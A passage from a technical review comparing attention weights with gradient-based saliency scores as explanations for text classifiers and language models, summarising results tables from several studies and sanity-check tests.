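The gradients are taken with respect to attention weights, not embeddings. They don't pass through the encoder, so they differ from the gradient scores in the planted-word tests.

The rankings can differ, as in this invented example with three positions and a logit of 1.6. The gradient here is taken of the logit, so it equals *u*.

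| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient (*u*) | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Attention-times-gradient | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Fall in logit after zeroing the weight | −0.90 | 1.03 | −0.40 |

The first position has the most attention, but removing it raises the logit because its *u* is below the average. Removing a position lowers the logit by exactly α(*u* − *f*) / (1 − α), where α is the attention weight, *u* is the gradient and *f* is the original logit. The product of α and *u* should usually be a better guide to this change than either alone, although it doesn't subtract *f*. This product is also gradient-times-input with the attention weight as the input, and it measures contribution, while the gradient alone measures sensitivity.

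Serrano and Smith trained six types of model on each dataset. Three had a single attention layer, over words. The other three also had an attention layer over sentences, and in these models they tested only the sentence layer. Each group of three included one model with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder and one with no encoder.

In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention-times-gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient. In models without an encoder, attention did as well as the gradient or better.

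Attention was better at choosing the single most important position than these results suggest. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the position with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the one with the highest gradient. The product of gradient and attention weight did better than attention alone in all 24. A position with a very high *u* but almost no attention weight would explain the gradient's poor result, because removing it hardly changes the weighted average.

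None of the rankings identified a small set of weights that explained the recurrent models' decisions. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither zeroing the highest weight nor zeroing a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. In those with attention over words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the weights had been zeroed. Models with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, changed their decisions after far fewer weights were zeroed, and models without an encoder after fewer still. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many hidden vectors. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace could change a BiLSTM's attention so much with little effect on its output.

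### ERASER's comparison

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients, LIME and random scores by deleting words from the input, so their results apply more directly to heat-maps over words. For five datasets, they put a BiLSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT. The texts in Evidence Inference (reports of clinical trials) and BoolQ were too long for BERT, so they used fixed word vectors instead. They call their gradient score "simple gradients", which could mean either a norm or a signed average.

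In each cell, the first number is comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and the second is sufficiency, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
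| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

The gradient had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on all except Evidence Inference and e-SNLI. Attention's lead in sufficiency was 0.015 or less on each of those five datasets, while the gradient led by more than 0.1 on the other two. On BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E, the gradient's sufficiency was slightly worse than random, so attention's lead there is little evidence that either method is faithful. LIME did best on both measures on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where the gradient did best.

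On six of the seven datasets, attention agreed better than the gradient with the evidence people marked. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.525 for agreement, compared with 0.072 for the gradient and 0.074 for random scores, yet its comprehensiveness was only 0.010. DeYoung and colleagues take results like this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful. But the BoolQ model had an F1 of only 0.471, and deleting words from the input of a model that performs so poorly may show little about whether any ranking of those words is faithful.

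### Attention rescaled with word scores

If attention weights mislead because the encoder mixes words together, a classifier with less mixing might have more faithful weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each hidden vector by its attention weight and by an extra number that depends only on the word at that position. In the simplest version, the classifier learns one weight for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and sums the entries of the result to get the extra number. Classifiers with this change had F1 scores close to those of ordinary ones.

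They tested five encoders on five datasets with two types of attention. The encoders were a BiLSTM, a CNN, BERT, a bidirectional GRU and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. They deleted words from the input in order of their scores until the label changed. The table gives the average share of words they had to delete, so lower is better. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary classifier and the second is for the simplest rescaled version. The figures for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients are averages of the published results for each dataset and type of attention.

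| Encoder | Attention | Attention-times-gradient | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.32 |
| LSTM | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.19 |
| GRU | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.19 | 0.31 / 0.18 |
| CNN | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| MLP | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.19 |

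In the ordinary classifiers, gradient-times-input beat plain attention on every encoder except BERT. Attention-times-gradient beat plain attention on all five encoders, and beat gradient-times-input on BERT, the CNN and the MLP. Integrated gradients did best of the four methods on the LSTM and the GRU, and narrowly did best on the CNN.

Chrysostomou and Aletras report that attention-times-gradient in the rescaled classifiers beat gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and word deletion in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they computed the other three scores on the ordinary classifiers, so these comparisons are between different models. For the GRU, attention-times-gradient looks far better than gradient-times-input, at 0.16 against 0.36. When both are computed on the rescaled GRU, the gap shrinks to 0.16 against 0.19. Most of the apparent advantage arises because the rescaled classifier changes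 its label after fewer deletions, whichever gradient-based score picks the words.

Attention-times-gradient is still ahead when the scores are compared within the rescaled classifiers, as the paper does in an appendix. It beats gradient-times-input on all five encoders, by 0.02 to 0.09, and integrated gradients on all but the LSTM. Rescaled attention overtakes the gradient scores only when it is multiplied by a gradient. The rescaled attention weights alone need 43% to 48% of the words, more than either gradient score needs on any encoder.

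BERT's poor result for gradient-times-input, 0.73, resembles its failures in the planted-word tests, but LayerNorm may not be the cause here. If the software had used the summed embeddings before LayerNorm, integrated gradients with a zero baseline should have ranked the words almost identically to gradient-times-input, but it needed only 0.55. The software may have used a different vector, or it may have included the gradient at the zero baseline, which could dominate the average that integrated gradients takes.

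### The case for input saliency

Bastings and Filippova argue that the dispute over attention had neglected the purpose of the explanations. The goal in most of the papers was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader was a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Researchers designed gradient methods, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation for that goal, and Bastings and Filippova consider it a coincidence that attention also gives one number per token. Convenience is not a good reason to prefer attention either, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

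For recurrent classifiers, most of the evidence favors gradient scores over attention. Gradient-times-input needed fewer deletions than plain attention on the LSTM and the GRU, and gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention throughout ERASER's results. Serrano and Smith's results are weaker support than they seem, because gradients with respect to attention weights leave out the encoder, as attention does. Those results do show that attention weights are incomplete even as a description of the last step.

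But Bastings and Filippova's further claim, that no argument for attention is possible for this goal and this reader, is too strong. In the retraining tests, attention weights were among the best methods for LSTMs on seven of eight datasets. Plain attention also beat gradient-times-input on BERT in Chrysostomou and Aletras's ordinary classifiers. Attention-times-gradient did better than gradient-times-input on three of the five ordinary encoders, even though it covers only the end of the path from the embeddings to the output and gradient-times-input covers all of it. So a developer can't choose between two scores just by asking which covers more of the network.

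Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method, and they accept that attention may suit other purposes. They cite a study by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. They also report an objection by Vashishth and colleagues to using text classifiers as the test case. Random attention weights hardly affect a text classifier's performance, but equal weights badly damage a translation model's, so findings from classifiers that barely need attention may not apply to models that depend on it.

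## Gradient scores against attention in transformers and large language models

A recurrent classifier with one attention layer has one attention weight per word. A transformer has thousands of attention weights for even a short sentence, so making an attention heat-map requires choosing how to combine them. Whether gradient scores beat attention in a transformer depends partly on that choice.

### From many attention matrices to one score per token

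Each head in each layer computes a square matrix of attention weights, where each row shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens. DistilBERT has six layers of 12 heads, so for the eight tokens of "I hate this so much!" it computes 72 matrices of 64 weights, or 4,608 weights in all. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites an earlier study of BERT in which some heads attended to the token at a fixed distance from the current one and others to tokens in a particular grammatical relation to it.

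The simplest way to get token scores from attention is to average the last layer's attention matrices across heads and take one row. In BERT, this is usually the row of the [CLS] token at the start of the text, because the classification head uses that token's vector. In a decoder-only model, it is the row of the last token. But by the last layer, each position's vector contains information from many other tokens.

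Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace information back to the input words. It averages the attention weights across heads in each layer, averages the result with an identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers. Attention flow, from the same paper, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the output position back to each input token.

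Suppose a two-layer model receives a start marker followed by "wonderful film". In the first layer, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "wonderful" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the marker gives 0.2 of its attention to "wonderful" and 0.8 to "film".

| Method | "wonderful" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
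| Flow | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.50 | 0.40 |

Attention in the last layer ranks "film" far above the other words, although much of what the marker received from that position came from "wonderful". Attention rollout and attention flow both rank "wonderful" first. However, all three methods ignore the value vectors and the output layer, so they produce the same heat-map for "positive" as for "negative" and can't show that a word counted against a label.

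Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed this in 2021 with a method that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads. It then combines the layers much as rollout does. Another method they published that year is easy to confuse with this one. According to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, that method first computes a relevance for each attention matrix by layer-wise relevance propagation, then uses gradients to average the heads and rollout to combine the layers.

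Such scores are the transformer equivalent of attention-times-gradient. When they beat raw attention, that is evidence that gradients help, but not evidence for gradient-times-input, which uses the embeddings.

### Adding and removing tokens

Ali and colleagues compared the dot product with most of these methods in their activation and pruning tests. Both tests keep only the highest-ranked tokens at each stage and replace the rest with the "unknown" token. The researchers scored activation by the area under the curve of the correct class's probability (higher is better) and pruning by the area under the curve of the squared change in the logits (lower is better).

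The first number in each cell is for activation and the second for pruning. Meld-S and Semaine contain dialogue. The repaired version is the dot product computed with the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisors held constant.

| Dataset | Random | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention | Dot product | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.664 / 3.97 | 0.712 / 2.56 | 0.713 / 2.43 | 0.821 / 2.26 | 0.847 / 2.10 | 0.908 / 1.56 |
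| IMDB | 0.673 / 2.16 | 0.708 / 1.65 | 0.738 / 1.04 | 0.872 / 1.63 | 0.920 / 0.87 | 0.939 / 0.65 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 / 4.25 | 0.542 / 3.73 | 0.554 / 2.85 | 0.675 / 2.21 | 0.652 / 2.09 | 0.750 / 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 / 9.12 | 0.663 / 7.77 | 0.659 / 6.55 | 0.762 / 7.40 | 0.772 / 6.69 | 0.838 / 4.88 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 / 2.87 | 0.515 / 1.90 | 0.520 / 1.71 | 0.611 / 1.61 | 0.651 / 1.41 | 0.713 / 1.23 |
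| Meld-S | 0.460 / 2.54 | 0.483 / 1.74 | 0.489 / 1.53 | 0.548 / 1.56 | 0.591 / 1.57 | 0.635 / 1.48 |
| Semaine | 0.432 / 1.92 | 0.451 / 1.42 | 0.441 / 1.40 | 0.532 / 1.37 | 0.529 / 1.43 | 0.606 / 1.08 |

Ali and colleagues ran attention flow on only one of the text datasets, SST-2, because it was too slow to run on the others. It scored 0.711 and 2.52 there, about the same as rollout.

In the activation test, the ordinary dot product beat last-layer attention and rollout on all seven datasets, usually by a wide margin. It also beat gradient-weighted attention on five, losing on tweet emotions (0.652 to 0.675) and narrowly on Semaine. The pruning results are closer. The dot product lost to rollout on hateful tweets (6.69 to 6.55, where lower is better) and Meld-S, and to every attention method on Semaine. Some of these gaps are as small as 0.01 and the tables have no error ranges, so the narrow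 wins and losses are weak evidence.

The difference between the two tests may come from the sign of the scores. The activation test starts by restoring tokens that support the class, and a signed score can leave opposing words until last. Raw attention can't separate supporting words from opposing ones. The pruning test orders tokens by absolute value, which removes this advantage, and the dot product's lead over rollout shrinks.

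Most of the repair's benefit came from the change to LayerNorm. On SST-2, holding only LayerNorm's divisors constant raised the activation result from 0.847 to 0.907, while holding only the attention weights constant raised it to 0.855. On IMDB, holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowered the result, from 0.920 to 0.911. The LayerNorm change is therefore the better choice for a developer who can make only one of the two.

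### Why the dot product worked on these classifiers

The dot product mostly failed to find planted words in BERT, so its success here needs an explanation. The SST-2 and IMDB classifiers reused the tokenizer and embeddings module of BERT models already trained on those datasets. They labelled 81.3% of SST-2 test sentences and 88.1% of IMDB reviews correctly. Full pretrained BERT models usually get over 90% on SST-2, so the rest of the SST-2 network was probably smaller than BERT or didn't start from BERT's pretrained weights. The paper doesn't give the number of layers.

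Ali and colleagues describe the input vectors for their conservation test as the positionally encoded embeddings in the first layer. The usual BERT software applies the first LayerNorm inside the embeddings module, so the dot product of gradient and input was not forced to zero if they took the gradient at the module's output. If they had taken it before that LayerNorm, the scores would have been mostly rounding error and unlikely to reach 0.847, when a random order scored 0.664.

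So the input vector is a plausible reason for the different results, but the smaller or less pretrained network may also have contributed. The code's README, *Official Code Implementation of The Paper*, links to the trained SST-2 and IMDB models. Researchers could use these models to compare dot products before and after the first LayerNorm.

Ali and colleagues also used the repaired score on a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier to see which names moved its output towards "positive" or "negative". They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names with the strongest positive scores included "lee", "barry" and "coen", and those with the strongest negative scores included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein". Raw attention could not have produced these two lists because it has no sign. But they did not swap the names and measure the effect, so the lists are hypotheses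 about the classifier's bias.

The heat-maps from Ali and colleagues need similar caution. In one positive SST-2 sentence, last-layer attention emphasised "eastwood", whereas the repaired score gave it little weight. They take the emphasis as a sign of over-confidence in names, but that is a judgement about which words should matter, and the classifier may really have relied on the name.

### Fine-tuned BERT

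In Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion tests on standard BERT classifiers, the dot-product form of gradient-times-input did worse than both plain attention and attention-times-gradient.

Eggen and colleagues tested attention with and without gradients on BERT models trained for SST-2, IMDb and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The scores they call gradient-based are attention weights multiplied by their gradients, with negative gradients set to zero, and averaged over all layers and heads. They did not test gradient-times-input. They replaced tokens with the mask token and computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also measured how often the top 20% alone gave the original label.

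The scores based only on attention did notably worse than those that included gradients. Methods that ran the classifier on many subsets of the tokens did best overall. But once Eggen and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, one gradient-weighted score performed about as well as SHAP, a widely used method of that kind. The gradient-weighted score needs only one forward and one backward pass.

They describe this score as a Shapley value, which is a player's average contribution over all the teams the player could join, with tokens as the players. Here a team's value is the sum of its members' scores, so a token contributes the same amount to every team. As Eggen and colleagues point out, the calculation only returns a scaled version of those scores. It therefore has no effect on the ranking, and the score's success comes from multiplying the marker's attention weights by their gradients.

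### Win rates on seven language models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made the broadest comparison for larger models, testing seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and compared it with a method they call "gradient". They don't specify whether this is a norm, a signed average or a product with the embedding, so the results can't be assigned to any one gradient score.

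The test keeps the top-scored 20% of tokens and measures how much of the prediction they preserve. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.78 probability of being positive, 0.72 when only the chosen tokens remain and 0.50 when the input is empty. The tokens preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the chosen tokens do, so 50% is chance level.

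The table gives win rates when the test deletes all the other tokens. The first number in each cell is for attention and the second for the gradient. Each result comes from up to 500 texts.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
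| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

Attention was ahead in 25 of the 28 comparisons, although seven of the gaps are under 5 points, within the range of the published uncertainty. The gradient did worse than chance in 14 cases and attention in 4. Basu and Chakraborty write that topic classification favours the gradient with both ways of replacing tokens, but when tokens were deleted, attention was ahead on AG News for every model except Mistral.

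In one review, "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" and did worse than every random set. In three other reviews, it also selected a minor word and missed the adjectives. In a decoder-only model, every later position can attend to the first tokens, which may give those tokens large gradients even when they carry no evidence for the label. This problem would be worse if the score was a norm, because a norm has no sign.

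### When the replacement, language or prompt changes

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with "retrieval infill", which replaces the other tokens with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that reveal the label. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill, while the gradient's stayed almost the same, at 83.4%, which put it ahead of attention. For Llama 3.1 on the same task, the gradient led with both methods, by 97.2% to 85.2% with deletion and 90.1% to 74.0% with infill.

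Deletion tests whether the selected words are enough on their own, and infill tests whether they still determine the prediction when other words could also influence it. A method can pass one test and fail the other. Infill is also flawed because a passage from another review can contain evidence for either label even after filtering. For GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty also tried masking words with the "unknown" token on 100 SST-2 sentences. Attention scored higher than the gradient with deletion (59.8% to 52.8%) but lower with the "unknown" token (12.9% to 22.0%). They exclude such masking from the main tests because it makes decoder-only models produce degenerate outputs.

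The better method also varied by language in sentiment datasets originally written in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. With deletion, Mistral's attention had a win rate of 72.6% on Arabic, compared with 39.9% for its gradient. On Turkish, the gradient had the higher rate, 71.5% to 57.2%. LFM2's gradient beat its attention on French and Chinese. How finely a tokenizer splits text in a language didn't predict these results. GPT-2 needs about eight times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, yet both methods had win rates of 65% to 66%.

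Some of the variation may come from how each run was set up. In the main results, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 15.8% on French with 20% of the tokens kept. In a separate analysis that varied the share of tokens kept, attention in both GPT-2 and LFM2 had a win rate of at least 49% on French at the same 20%. Such a large discrepancy makes the results for individual languages hard to rely on.

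The choice of prompt had a similarly large effect on the results for GPT-2. On SST-2, attention led by 10.7 points with one prompt, and the gradient led by 11.8 points with another. On e-SNLI, attention's lead ranged from −2.7 to 71.5 points. With the prompt that gave the largest lead, however, GPT-2 classified only 31% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing among three labels. The test can still measure which words affected its output, but the result is weak evidence about a model that can do the task.

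The same study's results for BERT don't favor attention in the same way. On IMDB, the top tokens chosen by the gradient preserved 0.519 of the prediction, compared with 0.385 for attention. The gradient's tokens were significantly better than random ones for 57.4% of reviews, and attention's were for 33.2%. The gradient was also slightly ahead on e-SNLI and BoolQ, while attention was ahead on SST-2 (0.398 to 0.394) and MultiRC. On those last four datasets, neither method was significantly better than random for any text.

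Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether attention and gradient highlights had higher win rates when they matched the words people had marked as evidence. For three language models on e-SNLI, the correlation between win rate and agreement with people was below 0.04 for both methods, so plausible highlights were no more likely to pass this test than implausible ones.

### Llama 3.1 and film reviews

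*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares specific gradient and attention scores on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model completes factual statements in Known 1000, answers questions about a passage in SQuAD, and identifies the sentiment of a review in IMDb. On SQuAD and IMDb, the test changes only the passage or the review in the prompt.

Disruption replaces the top-scored tokens with zero vectors, and recovery replaces all the others. Both measure the probability of the correct next token, averaged over different numbers of replaced tokens. Good saliency scores give low disruption and high recovery. Each cell gives disruption, then recovery.

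| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.22 / 22.78 | 50.64 / 52.39 | 84.44 / 85.93 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.26 / 24.83 | 21.96 / 82.04 | 79.68 / 91.57 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 6.57 / 25.78 | 17.06 / 89.46 | 79.89 / 91.42 |
| Rollout | 13.26 / 15.72 | 40.58 / 69.43 | 85.33 / 92.47 |
| Gradient | 12.14 / 22.94 | 49.95 / 46.68 | 84.52 / 84.58 |
| Gradient-times-input | 12.58 / 21.27 | 34.07 / 63.22 | 82.65 / 84.34 |
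| Integrated gradients | 9.92 / 24.49 | 17.92 / 79.53 | 81.29 / 92.41 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 5.79 / 33.88 | 17.73 / 92.51 | 69.34 / 99.51 |

Last-layer and averaged attention beat gradient-times-input on both disruption and recovery in all three tasks. On IMDb, the only text classification task, gradient-times-input was slightly better than random on disruption and slightly worse on recovery. If the overall score is recovery minus disruption, gradient-times-input scored 1.69 on IMDb, compared with 1.49 for random, 7.14 for rollout and 11.89 for last-layer attention. It beat rollout overall on the other two tasks, but by only 0.3 on SQuAD.

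Jantsch and colleagues describe gradient-times-input as the gradient scaled by the embedding, which could mean either that they summed the products or that they took their norm. Their results suggest a sum, because both norms in *Jacobian Scopes* did far better than random on smaller Llama models in a similar test.

A conservation check on Known 1000 supports the same conclusion. The average gap between the summed gradient-times-input scores and the logit was 1.01, apparently measured relative to the logit. The simplest interpretation is that the scores summed to almost zero. Unlike BERT's normalization, Llama's doesn't force a token's dot product to zero, but the product can still be small if the embedding is short compared with the vectors that the blocks add to it.

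The new method did best overall on all three tasks, and it is closer to gradient-times-input than to attention. It sends the output vector of the target token backwards through the network and takes the dot product of the result with each token's embedding. Its backward pass differs from that of gradient-times-input by holding the normalization divisors constant, as Ali and colleagues do, and simplifying the activation functions. Within each attention head, it also gives half the weight to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Since a dot product with the embedding can identify important tokens, gradient-times-input's poor result on Llama is a problem with the ordinary gradient.

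Jantsch and colleagues report the same ranking of methods for Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-2 models. They chose equal weights for the two kinds of pathway partly based on results on Known 1000. This may have helped the method on that dataset, but not on IMDb, where its lead was largest.

### Evidence that hides behind the softmax

*GIM* (2025) identifies another reason ordinary gradients may underestimate a token's importance in a language model. Suppose an attention head splits its attention equally between two positions that carry the same evidence, and attending to either gives a logit of 2. Lowering one position's attention score shifts attention to the other, so the logit stays at 2. The gradient through the attention scores is therefore zero for both positions, and deleting either one also has no effect. *GIM* calls this compensation "self-repair".

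Holding the attention weights constant avoids the problem, because each position then gets credit for half the logit. *GIM* proposes a different change to the backward pass and reports more faithful results on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Other recent work suggests that some methods may be better than either gradients or attention alone. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to each embedding and measures how robust the prediction is to it. On six language models and three tasks, it reportedly did better than gradient, attention and other perturbation methods. Huang and Chan combine gradients and attention, using gradients to weight a layer's channels and attention to weight its tokens. They found that no method was consistently best on soft sufficiency.

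### Wins and losses

Gradient scores have compared better with attention on classifiers trained for one task than on prompted language models. There are exceptions for both kinds of model, and the studies differ in their tests and in how they computed the gradient score. The counts in the table are of datasets, model-and-dataset pairs or tests, as marked.

| Study | Model and task | Gradient score | Attention score | Test | Result |
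|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Classifiers with BERT embeddings, seven datasets | Dot product | Last layer | Activation; pruning | Gradient ahead on 7; on 6 |
| Ali and colleagues | Same | Dot product | Rollout | Activation; pruning | Gradient ahead on 7; on 4 |
| Ali and colleagues | Same | Dot product | Gradient-weighted | Activation; pruning | Gradient ahead on 5; on 5 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | BERT, average of five datasets | Gradient-times-input | Plain attention | Deletion until the label changes | Attention ahead |
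| Eggen and colleagues | BERT, sentiment and topics | Attention-times-gradient | Plain attention | Masking | Gradient ahead |
| Basu and Chakraborty | BERT, five datasets | Not specified | Average of all layers | Share of prediction kept | Gradient ahead on 3 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Seven language models, four English tasks | Not specified | Average of all layers | Win rate, deletion | Attention ahead in 25 of 28 pairs |
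| Basu and Chakraborty | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, e-SNLI | Not specified | Average of all layers | Win rate, infill | Gradient ahead on both models |
| Huang and Chan | Llama 8B, SST-2 | Gradient-times-input | Plain attention | Four deletion-type tests | Attention ahead in 3 |
| Huang and Chan | Llama 8B, BoolQ | Gradient-times-input | Plain attention | Same four tests | Gradient ahead in 4 |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, facts, questions and reviews | Gradient-times-input, probably summed | Last layer or average | Recovery minus disruption | Attention ahead on all 3 |
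| Jantsch and colleagues | Same | Same | Rollout | Recovery minus disruption | Gradient ahead on 2, attention on IMDb |

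## Tests that alter the model or perturb the input

Saliency scores that describe a classifier should change when its decision process changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Neither requirement is enough alone, because random scores would meet the first and a fixed left-to-right ranking of words would meet the second.

### Randomised weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the first requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the scores before and after. They studied only image classifiers. The gradient changed substantially. But with gradient-times-input, the shape of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed scores' rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost at once. The product includes the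 pixel's own value, so a background of zeros scores zero whatever the weights are.

In text, saliency scores are less likely to resemble the input, because token scores usually sum the gradient-input products over hundreds of embedding dimensions. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT classifier for SST-2 and computed integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. In both versions, the median cosine similarity between the scores before and after randomisation was close to zero. They didn't test gradient-times-input itself. Passing such a check also shows little about faithfulness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient.

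The gradient norm did worse in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), which ran a version of the test on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller variant of each, using four datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers trained two classifiers from the same pretrained encoder but with different random starting weights in the head. They made an untrained classifier by giving the first one a random head. They then compared the quarter of tokens that scored highest under each classifier, using Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either). Two random rankings would give about 14%.

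| Score | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained classifiers agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions, yet their gradient norms were no more alike than those of the first trained classifier and an untrained one. The comparison was uneven because the untrained classifier had exactly the same encoder as the first, whereas training could change the last two encoder layers of the second. The gradient passes through the encoder, so sharing it should make the norms similar. The result suggests that the norm depends heavily on the encoder and only a little on what the head has learned.

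Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure when the scores beat random rankings in a deletion test on the untrained classifiers. But a classifier with a random head still computes a definite function of the text, and a faithful score should find the words that affect its output. Zafar and colleagues left the dot product out of both randomisation tests because it had done worse than the norm on the trained models. For BERT on SST-2, changing the label required deleting 62% of the tokens when they were ranked by the dot product, 50% when ranked by the norm and 61% when ranked at random.

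Differences between the two trained classifiers are also hard to interpret. For one SST-2 sentence that both labelled positive, the six tokens ranked highest by the norm included "substance" and "coloring" for one classifier and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" were in both sets. If several words support the label, the classifiers may really have relied on different ones.

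### Shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the second requirement on a network that reads handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so the new network's output matched the original's output for each image. The gradients also matched, but gradient-times-input gave different heat-maps because the pixel values multiplied by the gradient had changed. By shifting the pixels in the pattern of a checkered box instead, they could make the box appear in a digit's heat-map.

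The same algebra applies to an LSTM text classifier. Adding a vector *c* to every embedding and subtracting its effect from the first layer's biases leaves the predictions, gradients and gradient norms unchanged, but it changes each token's dot product by *g* · *c*, where *g* is the token's gradient. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the dot products were 0.10 for "not" and 0.70 for "good". A shift of (4, 0) makes them 2.10 and 1.90, which reverses the ranking.

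In BERT, one could add *c* to every word embedding and subtract it from every position vector without changing their sum or anything the model computes from it. But the dot product of the gradient with the word embedding alone, which Madsen and colleagues used on RoBERTa, would again change by *g* · *c*. This score therefore depends partly on an arbitrary split between word and position vectors.

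These shifts move the embeddings relative to zero, the baseline for the dot product. Subtracting the vocabulary's average embedding before taking the dot product would cancel the shifts, because the average moves by the same amount.

### A second network that redirects the gradient

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately changed a classifier's gradients while keeping its predictions almost the same. They did this by merging the classifier with a small second network, which they call a Facade.

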